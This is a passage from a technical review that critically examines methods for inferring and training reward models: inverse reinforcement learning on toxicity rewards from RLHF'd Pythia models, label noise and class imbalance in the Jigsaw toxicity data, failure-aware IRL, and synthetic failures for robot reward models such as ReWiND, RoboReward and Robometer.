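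The threshold also makes the recovered reward look less faithful than it may be. The 410M reward and the original classifier agreed on only 72% of the 500 test comments, so they disagreed on 140. The appendix's percentages imply that the reward flagged 303 comments as toxic and the classifier 179. With those totals, they would have disagreed on 124 comments even if they had ranked all of them identically.

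The same freedom in b affects how to interpret the rewards. Joselowitz and colleagues compared eight rewards, taken from different points in training, that classified text about equally well. Some gave toxic text large penalties, while others gave non-toxic text large bonuses. They interpret these patterns as different human preferences, but adding a constant to every reward turns penalties into bonuses without changing which text a policy should prefer.

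Training new models on the inferred rewards is a stronger test. The table gives the probability of toxic output on RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts:

| Training | 70M | 410M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before RLHF | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| RLHF with the original reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| RLHF with the inferred reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| RLHF with a reward inferred from poor demonstrations | 16.5% | 23.6% |

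For the 70M model, the inferred reward worked as well as the original. The 410M result is less informative because the original reward had barely reduced toxicity.

### When the demonstrations are no better than the alternatives

The last row of the table comes from models whose RLHF had failed. Most of their texts were about as toxic after training as before, so the label "better" was close to random. The 70M reward inferred from these pairs classified every test comment as non-toxic, for an accuracy of 50%. The 410M reward identified only 18% of the toxic comments.

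A bad threshold contributed here too. The 70M reward averaged above 400 for both classes, and the two averages were only 1.2 apart, so a threshold of zero could not separate them. The reward was also faulty, since training on it made the 70M model more toxic than it was before RLHF. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest using such a collapse to detect failed RLHF. An auditor would first have to rule out a failure of the IRL fit, which could look the same.

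Their noise tests do not show how many wrong labels the method can tolerate, because they never changed any labels and fit the reward again. In the small test, they added random errors to the finished reward scores, and classification held up until the errors had a standard deviation of about 0.25. In the larger test, the 70M reward deteriorated at a standard deviation of only 0.01. Errors that small would hardly affect scores that vary by 5 or more, so they probably added the noise to the reward's weights instead.

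A simple case shows what wrong labels would do. Suppose the same comparison occurs many times, with a share ε of the copies in the wrong order. For a positive reward gap g, the average loss is

−(1 − ε)g + 2εg = (3ε − 1)g.

If less than a third of the copies are wrong, a larger gap between the two texts' rewards always lowers the loss, and the reward ranks the texts correctly. If between one-third and two-thirds are wrong, the loss is lowest when the gap is zero, so both texts get the same reward.

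With a penalty factor of k instead of 2, the limit is 1/(k + 1). Joselowitz and colleagues used a factor of 5 for the 70M model and 10 for the 410M model, so the limits were about 17% and 9% if the loss otherwise had the same form. The heavy penalty is meant to stop the reward from favouring toxic text, but it also makes the fit more sensitive to mislabelled pairs.

### Errors and class shares in the Jigsaw data

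How much this matters depends on the quality of the labels. van Aken, Risch and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification*, counted the classes in Jigsaw's 223,549 comments from Wikipedia talk pages. A comment can have several labels:

| Label | Comments | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None of the six | 201,081 | 89.9% |
| Toxic | 21,384 | 9.6% |
| Obscene | 12,140 | 5.4% |
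| Insult | 11,304 | 5.1% |
| Identity hate | 2,117 | 0.9% |
| Severe toxic | 1,962 | 0.9% |
| Threat | 689 | 0.3% |

Jigsaw's second large collection comes from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports that 8% of its roughly 2 million comments are toxic. Each comment's label is the fraction of its annotators who called it toxic. Most comments had about ten annotators, but Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, found that the number ranged from 3 to 4,936. A score of 0.67 from three people is much less reliable than the same score from thousands.

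Annotators often disagree about toxicity. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.5 for the label "toxic" on Wikipedia comments, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. If annotators call about 10% of comments toxic, an alpha of 0.5 means two annotators disagree on only 9% of comments. But when one annotator calls a comment toxic, a second agrees only about 55% of the time. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) finds little disagreement on most Wikipedia comments, possibly because most are clearly non-toxic.

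Some of the disagreement is systematic. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* also cites a study of Civil Comments in which African American and LGBTQ annotators rated comments as more toxic than a control group did. When Arhin and colleagues relabelled 100 comments from each of three datasets, some labels depended on whether they imagined the speaker as belonging to the group being discussed. They advise against treating every disagreement as an error, because a toxicity label, unlike the label on a photograph of a kayak, can be right in one context and wrong in another.

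Because toxic comments are rare, even a low error rate can fill the toxic class with many non-toxic comments. Suppose 10% of comments are truly toxic and annotators mislabel 2% of each class. Of every 1,000 comments, 98 are correctly labelled toxic and 18 are falsely labelled toxic, so about 16% of the comments labelled toxic are really non-toxic. Only 0.2% of those labelled non-toxic are wrong. If an analyst balances the classes by drawing 750 comments with each label, the sample will contain about 116 false examples of toxicity and two false examples of non-toxicity. Almost all the errors in the balanced data are therefore non-toxic comments labelled toxic, even though annotators mislabelled both classes at the same rate.

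The error rates in this example are invented, and the actual rates in the Pythia experiments may have been lower. The 410M reward classified as toxic 95% of the comments labelled toxic. That would be hard if 16% of those comments were non-toxic, unless the reward had learned to repeat the annotators' mistakes.

*Mitigating the Impact of Labeling Errors on Training via Rockafellian Relaxation* (2024) combines class imbalance with label noise, using Jigsaw comments of which 3% are toxic and corrupting between 1% and 20% of the labels. If 5% of the labels in each class are flipped, 63% of the comments labelled toxic are actually non-toxic. The study trains classifiers rather than inferring a reward, but a reward fitted to the same labels would face the same problem.

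### Extra weight for failures

Patel and colleagues argue that standard IRL learns too little from difficult pairs. Their failure-aware IRL gives extra weight to "failures", which are pairs that the current reward ranks in the wrong order or scores almost equally. One version finds failures from the reward gap alone. Another also uses toxicity labels to find misclassified texts.

The reward is the sum of a base part, which learns from all pairs, and a correction part for failures. The training loss is

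base loss + λ × loss on failures + (λ/2) × squared size of the correction weights.

The loss on failures is also stricter. The max-margin version requires a larger gap, and the MaxEnt version can use a lower temperature, so the same gap has a greater effect. The weight λ starts at 10 and decays. In the version without labels, the share of pairs that count as failures falls from 20% to zero over 100 rounds.

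The tests used 20,000 pairs for each of several small language models. The table gives results for Pythia-410M. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and this version of STARC distance runs from 0 to 2:

| Method | F1 | AUROC | STARC distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max-margin IRL | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 ± 0.002 |
| MaxEnt IRL | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 ± 0.003 |
| Max-margin, failures from labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 ± 0.007 |
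| MaxEnt, failures from labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 ± 0.016 |
| Max-margin, failures from reward gaps | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 ± 0.037 |
| MaxEnt, failures from reward gaps | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 ± 0.011 |

The best classifier, in the last row, is further from the true reward than either standard method. Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels has the lowest STARC distance, but their table shows the opposite. The versions that do come closer to the true reward use toxicity labels that the standard methods did not have.

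Other results favour the new method. On 10,000 Jigsaw comments, its accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 77.0% for MaxEnt IRL. It alone was right on 1,001 comments, and MaxEnt IRL alone was right on 457. Language models trained on the new method's reward wrote toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward. The accuracy gain was smallest for threats, the rarest kind of toxicity. There, the new method alone was right on 31 comments and MaxEnt IRL alone on 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

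A good reward will probably rank a mislabelled pair in the opposite order to its label, so the pair will count as a failure. Suppose 10% of the copies of one comparison are in the wrong order. Ordinary MaxEnt IRL infers a reward gap of ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20. Counting each failure twice lowers the gap to ln(0.9 / 0.2) = 1.50. At λ = 10, each failure counts eleven times, once in the base loss and ten times in the extra loss, so the wrong copies outweigh the correct ones by 1.1 to 0.9. The gap then falls to zero and stays there, because if it became negative, the correct copies would count as failures and push it back up.

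Decaying λ limits the damage because the extra weight fades during training, and Patel and colleagues chose the decay partly to avoid overfitting to noise. They acknowledge that their method can treat an ambiguous preference as an error and that the labels it uses may be wrong. Their ratio experiment supports this concern, since failure-aware IRL did no better than standard IRL, or slightly worse, when few pairs contrasted toxic with non-toxic text. In such data, many near-ties are probably pairs of non-toxic texts that carry little information about toxicity. Like other methods that favour poorly fitted examples, failure-aware IRL cannot distinguish rare pairs from mislabelled ones.

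### Does the feasible set really shrink?

Patel and colleagues also prove that failures shrink the feasible reward set, and conclude that their method makes the reward less ambiguous. In the max-margin case, the set shrinks because standard IRL requires a gap of at least M for every pair and the new method requires a larger gap for failures. Any reward that meets the new requirements therefore also meets the old ones.

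But much of this shrinkage is only a change of scale. Suppose a reward has two weights, and two pairs require w₁ ≥ 1 and w₂ ≥ 1. If the second pair is a failure, its requirement might become w₂ ≥ 2. That excludes the weights (1, 1) but not (2, 2), which is the same reward on a larger scale. Any linear reward that orders every pair correctly can meet any set of margins if multiplied by a large enough number. Once the rewards are normalised, as they are in STARC, the two methods allow the same set of rewards. Patel and colleagues note that the margin can be rescaled along with the weights.

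If the weights have a maximum length, a larger margin does shrink the set of possible rewards, because a reward can no longer meet the margin just by scaling up its weights. But a smaller set is not always better. If two texts are almost equally toxic, a large margin may exclude the true reward, and a mislabelled pair excludes it at any margin.

For MaxEnt IRL, the proof compares the rewards whose total loss stays below a fixed limit. Extra weight on failures raises the loss, so fewer rewards qualify. Extra weight on easy or mislabelled pairs would do the same, so the result does not show that failures are especially informative. The proof's argument about lower temperatures fails for pairs already in the right order. For a gap of 1, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.13, so more rewards can qualify.

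Patel and colleagues also infer that results from the failure-aware methods should vary no more between runs than those from standard IRL. But in their table, the spread in STARC distance is 0.002 to 0.003 for the standard methods and 0.007 to 0.037 for the failure-aware ones. The better classification and the lower toxicity after retraining are evidence for the method, but the theorem does not explain them.

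### Balancing the kinds of harm

Threats make up only 0.3% of the Wikipedia comments, so even a dataset with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments may contain very few threats. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) balance the kinds of harm instead, by collecting 1,000 harmful requests in each of seven categories. They had a language model write refusals as demonstrations and inferred a separate reward for each category. The rewards were higher for the demonstrated refusal than for a model's own reply in 91.1% of pairs.

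On StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, the open model Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.936 with seven rewards and 0.918 with one. Cheng and colleagues changed the data and the reward model together in their main comparisons, so they did not isolate the effect of balance.

They also weight examples, but only when training the policy, after fitting the rewards. Their formula gives an example more weight when the demonstration clearly differs from the model's own reply and when the reward gap is large. This is roughly the opposite of failure-aware IRL, although they describe the method as concentrating on the hardest cases. The weights raised the StrongReject score from 0.892 to 0.936 for Llama and from 0.596 to 0.880 for Qwen-2-7B.

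The part of the weight that depends on the individual example varies little. It is the sigmoid of a dissimilarity that normally lies between 0 and 1, so it ranges from 0.50 to 0.73. Within that range, no example can count more than about one and a half times as much as another in its category, so a single bad demonstration has much less influence than a failure that counts eleven times.

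## Robot reward models trained mostly on successes: synthetic failures

Most recorded robot demonstrations show the task going well, so a reward model trained on them gets few examples of behavior that should score low. If every training video is labeled with the top score, the model can fit the data by giving every video that score. If the target is progress, running from 0 at the start of a video to 1 at the end, the model can fit it by counting frames. In both cases, the model would also reward failed attempts.

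### Failed demonstrations in MaxEnt IRL

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, added a separate set of failed demonstrations to MaxEnt IRL, which otherwise has only its own generated behaviour as a contrast. Their reward has two sets of weights, R(s, a) = (w_D + w_F) · φ(s, a). The usual gradient adjusts w_D until the predicted feature counts match those of the successes. The other weights follow from a formula:

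w_F = (predicted counts − counts in the failures) / λ.

If the current policy hits an obstacle on 10% of runs and the failed demonstrations hit it on 90%, then with λ = 2 the obstacle's weight in w_F is −0.4. If the failures reach the target as often as the policy does, the target's weight in w_F is zero, so a failure in one respect does not penalize everything else in the demonstration. The value of λ starts large and shrinks during the fit, which brings in the failures gradually and keeps the weights from oscillating.

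Shiarlis and colleagues tested the new method on a simulated robot that had to reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle. The method earned more true reward than MaxEnt IRL, even when the failed demonstrations also reached the target. MaxEnt IRL inferred a flat reward around the obstacle, while the new method inferred a lower reward there. The advantage persisted when they raised the number of starting states for the successes from 5 to 2,000 and kept 5 for the failures.

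Both methods converge only when the predicted counts match those in the successes. If the methods use the same features, the failures can therefore change the reward only where the successes do not determine it or where the fit stops early. Early stopping may be common. If the successes contain no collisions, the best collision weight is minus infinity, and gradient steps approach it slowly, whereas the failures lower the weight immediately. All the fits in this comparison stopped after 60 iterations.

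The researchers also used 47 recordings of an expert steering a telepresence robot around a person. For safety, they produced the 59 failures in a simulator, where they deliberately made the robot run into people or follow them. The true reward was unknown, so they fitted one MaxEnt reward to the successes and another to the failures, treated both as the truth, and generated new demonstrations from them. The new method again performed best, but these demonstrations came from the same model of behaviour that the method assumes.

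*Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Li and Zhang) presents a later Bayesian method that turns failures into half-space constraints on the reward. Both approaches require someone to record failures, which is slow and sometimes dangerous on real robots.

### ReWiND: playing successes backwards

Two recent systems, ReWiND and RoboReward, make failure examples out of successful videos. Both use supervised learning to train a neural network that takes a video and an instruction and predicts the score attached to them. They do not invert a model of planning to infer which reward would have led a demonstrator to act that way. The network can therefore learn from low scores only if the training data contain them.

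*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) starts from a successful video of T frames, where the target at frame t is t/T. It picks a random frame i, plays the video forwards to that frame, then plays k frames backwards and discards the rest. The target falls during the backward part, so with T = 16, i = 10 and k = 4, it climbs to 0.63 and then drops to 0.38. If the robot was just grasping a cup at frame 10, the edited video looks as if the robot grasped the cup and then dropped it.

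Each training video has an 80% chance of being rewound. Some rewound videos reverse only the last three frames, to imitate near-successes. A video also has a 20% chance of being paired with an instruction from another task, in which case its target is zero throughout. The network minimises the squared error between its predictions and these targets.

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues used five demonstrations of each of 20 simulated tasks, plus about 356,000 trajectories from Open X-Embodiment. They then took 17 other tasks and collected failed, nearly successful and successful attempts by policies in training. The table shows how well the predicted reward rises with time in successful demonstrations, how well it ranks the three kinds of attempt, and the average gap between adjacent kinds. The first two columns are rank correlations:

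| Version | Rise in successful videos | Ranking of attempts | Reward gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| No rewinding | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Position marked on every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| No demonstrations from the test environment | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Rewinding clearly helped with the ranking. The version without it still had the mismatched instructions, so the comparison measures the effect of rewinding, not of synthetic failures in general. The third row shows the effect of the frame-counting shortcut. When every frame carries a position marker, the network can predict progress partly from the marker. That version scored best on successful videos but was worse at recognising failures, so testing only on successes would have led to choosing the wrong model. The full version marks only the first frame.

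ReWiND's rewards also trained better policies than rival rewards did. On eight new simulated tasks, the typical success rate was 79% after 100,000 steps, about twice that of the best rival. On a real two-armed robot, about an hour of training raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%, while a rival reward raised it from 8% to 10%. During the real training, the policy also received a large bonus whenever a human supervisor signalled success. In simulation, training with the bonus alone gave success rates near zero, so the predicted progress mattered. The comparison with and without rewinding covered only the reward's predictions, so it does not show how much rewinding improved the policies.

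### RoboReward: new instructions and earlier endings

*RoboReward* makes synthetic failures by keeping the video of a successful episode and changing the instruction. The successful episodes come from Open X-Embodiment and start with the top score of 5. GPT-5 mini describes each video and plans how it could deserve lower scores under other instructions. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, then writes an instruction for each score from 1 to 4, and GPT-5 mini checks the results. If the video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot, "clean the pot on the stove" would earn a 1, while an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf would earn partial credit because the robot moved the pepper.

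The second technique keeps the instruction and cuts the video short at set fractions of its length. GPT-5 mini again checks the scores. The researchers added real attempts from RoboArena, a project where human evaluators score robot policies, which brought the total to 45,072 training examples. They then trained two vision-language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to predict an episode's final score from 1 to 5.

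The benchmark, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 examples whose scores people checked. The measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and correct scores. A model that always answered 5 would have an error of 2 on a test with equal numbers of all five scores. The 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest error of 22 models, 0.665, followed by GPT-5 mini with 0.691. The researchers tested the value of the synthetic failures on the smaller model:

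| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Error on whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the original model | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Successes and RoboArena | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, with new instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, with new instructions and shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training on successes and RoboArena alone made the model worse on the full benchmark than no training. This is consistent with the model having learned from thousands of top scores to score too high. Adding both kinds of synthetic failure cut the error by more than 40%.

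However, the failures in the rest of the benchmark were generated by the same process as those in the training data, and RoboArena counts for only about a twentieth of the overall average. Adding synthetic failures to the training data made no noticeable difference on RoboArena's real failures. The researchers conclude that real failures from a single type of robot are too narrow to teach a general reward model. That is plausible, but the benchmark cannot show whether the models learned to recognize failure more broadly or only became familiar with failures generated this way. The models in the last three rows had also already been trained on 7,337 RoboArena examples, so the comparison does not show what synthetic failures would contribute without any real ones.

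GPT-5 mini's second place also calls for some caution. The model had filtered the synthetic examples before people checked them, removing cases where it disagreed with the score, and the checkers saw its reasoning. This may help explain why it did better than the larger GPT-5, whose error was 0.811.

The robot experiment avoids these problems because people judged the outcomes. A robot arm learned two tasks with different rewards, and the table gives success rates over 20 trials:

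| Reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward's model came much closer to the human reward than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model. The experiment did not include a RoboReward model trained without synthetic failures.

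### Whether synthetic failures resemble real ones

A rewound video shows a robot undoing its work along the same path, but many real failures look different. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of a robot that pours nuts from a cup and spills some beside the plate. Unlike in a rewound video, the nuts don't return to the cup, and ReWiND's predicted reward kept rising through the spill.

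Tian and colleagues checked three reward models' rankings of RoboArena attempts against human scores. The models ordered 72–77% of pairs of attempts correctly for picking up and placing objects, but only 52–62% for tool use, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers argue that perturbed copies of successful attempts cannot represent the failures that arise when a robot reacts to its own mistakes.

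This is weaker evidence against rewinding than it seems, because Tian and colleagues trained ReWiND on Open X-Embodiment without demonstrations from the test scenes. In Zhang and colleagues' own test, the ranking correlation fell to 0.18 under that condition, even with rewinding. The other two models, which do not use ReWiND's method, had similar trouble with tool use.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, offer a more direct comparison. Their model predicts progress and also judges which of two videos better fulfils an instruction. They tested it on videos from six new scenes, using Kendall's tau between the predicted rewards and the correct order of failed, suboptimal and successful attempts:

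| Training | Kendall's tau | Reward gap between success and failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no recorded failures | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and recorded failures | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The comparisons in the second row use rewound videos and videos of other tasks, so much of the improvement is possible without recording any failures. That row also adds a new training objective, and either the objective or the new comparisons could be responsible. Adding recorded failures improved the ranking further. Most of them had no progress labels, but the model only had to learn that a success on the same task was better.

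The architecture matters too. Liang and colleagues trained an enlarged version of ReWiND's network with the same data and objectives, and it had a tau of 0.01. A poor result from ReWiND in new scenes may therefore reflect its small network more than its synthetic failures.

### Wrong labels and signs of the generation process

Synthetic failures reduce class imbalance but can introduce label noise, because nobody watches each video to label it. Suppose a robot puts down a cup and withdraws its arm. Reversing the last three of 16 frames shows the arm returning to a cup that is still in the right place, yet ReWiND's target falls from 1 to 0.81. Shortening a video to create a failure can also produce a wrong label if the recording continued after the task was finished, because the shortened video may still show a complete success. Liang and colleagues inspected ten trajectories from each data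 source to find out when the task ended.

When a model is trained with squared error, its best prediction for similar-looking videos is the average of their labels. If 10% of the videos of a finished task are wrongly labeled 0, the predicted reward for finishing falls from 1 to 0.9. Scattered errors like these do limited damage, and a model that picks the most likely of five scores could ignore them. But a model would learn a consistent error, such as labeling a slightly open drawer as closed, as part of the task.

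RoboReward's automatic check should catch some errors, but GPT-5 mini both plans the synthetic failures and approves them, so it can misread a video the same way at both steps. It also receives only one frame per second. *RoboReward* documents similar mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. In one video the drawer stayed shut, but that model described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling, and gave a score of 5.

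A reward model could also learn to recognise how the failures were made. A language model writes RoboReward's low-scoring instructions, which must begin with a verb and use fewer than 25 words. If their style differs from that of the original instructions, the reward model could use the text alone to help guess the score. The pipeline reduces this risk by having the same language model correct the originals and by asking for matching style. Shortened videos may also be recognisable, because they often stop mid-movement, while a real failed attempt can run to its full length and end with the arm at rest. One test for such shortcuts is to hide the video, or show only its last frame, and check how well the model still predicts the score.

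Zhang and colleagues expect physically impossible rewound videos to do no harm, since a robot will never produce them. This addresses the concern about wrong rewards for impossible events, but a model that has learned to spot reversed motion may still miss a failure that moves forwards. Video length could also give away the synthetic failures, and Liang and colleagues removed that cue by sampling eight frames from every video.

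In their robot experiments, RoboReward's smaller model often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, the kind of mistake that the new instructions should teach it to penalise. Wrong labels, a learned shortcut or the unfamiliar scene could explain these scores. Training with the model's rewards raised success on one task from 20% to 55%, compared with 85% for Robometer.

### Which failures are worth collecting

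Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, compared four sources of failures while keeping the successful robot demonstrations fixed. In the one that took the most effort, an operator guided the arm through a mistake and the robot replayed it. The others were a policy's own attempts, videos of people failing at the task by hand, and scripted failures in a simulated copy of the scene. People scored all the failures except the simulated ones, which received 0.2 points for each of five stages completed in order.

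The researchers fine-tuned Robometer on each of the four sources, then trained a robot with the resulting rewards on three tasks. Average success was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73.3% with the fine-tuned versions. The operator's failures gave the best average, but with 20 trials per task, the differences among the sources could easily be due to chance. Easily produced failures, including simulated ones with automatic labels, were therefore useful additions to a model that had already seen many recorded failures, but the results do not show whether they could replace those recorded failures.

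In the cup-stacking task, some cups were already stacked at the start, and the original Robometer predicted about 50% progress before the robot had moved anything. Training on this overgenerous reward lowered the success rate from 45% to 5%.

Adding simulated failures improved the reward model's rankings up to about ten per task, but with 25 or 30 the model was worse than before fine-tuning. Twenty of the policy's own attempts per task also made it worse. Larger datasets came with longer training, so overtraining could be the cause. Visual realism made no difference with five simulated failures per task. With ten, realistic scenes improved the model and plain ones harmed it, although the two also used different simulators.

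Other systems try to make the failures more varied. *DenseReward* (2026) disturbs particular stages of a task so that the gripper misses, the arm collides or the object falls. The reward decays after a collision or missed grasp and rises again if the robot recovers from a collision. Unlike rewinding, this can teach a model to lower the reward while the robot continues to make new movements. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) collects 124,354 trajectories covering failures in 85 tasks. For 29,500 of these trajectories, it marks when the failure happened, what kind it was and whether the robot recovered. Policies trained on a reward that predicts both task completion and these failure details did better on five tasks than policies trained on completion alone.

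Choosing between such reward models without training a robot remains difficult. In *RoboReward*'s simulated tests, a reward model's accuracy correlated at 0.83 with the success of the policies trained on it. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.40, which was not statistically significant, between ranking quality and success on real robots over 15 combinations of reward and task. Their benchmark identified the bad cup-stacking reward but could not reliably rank the better ones.
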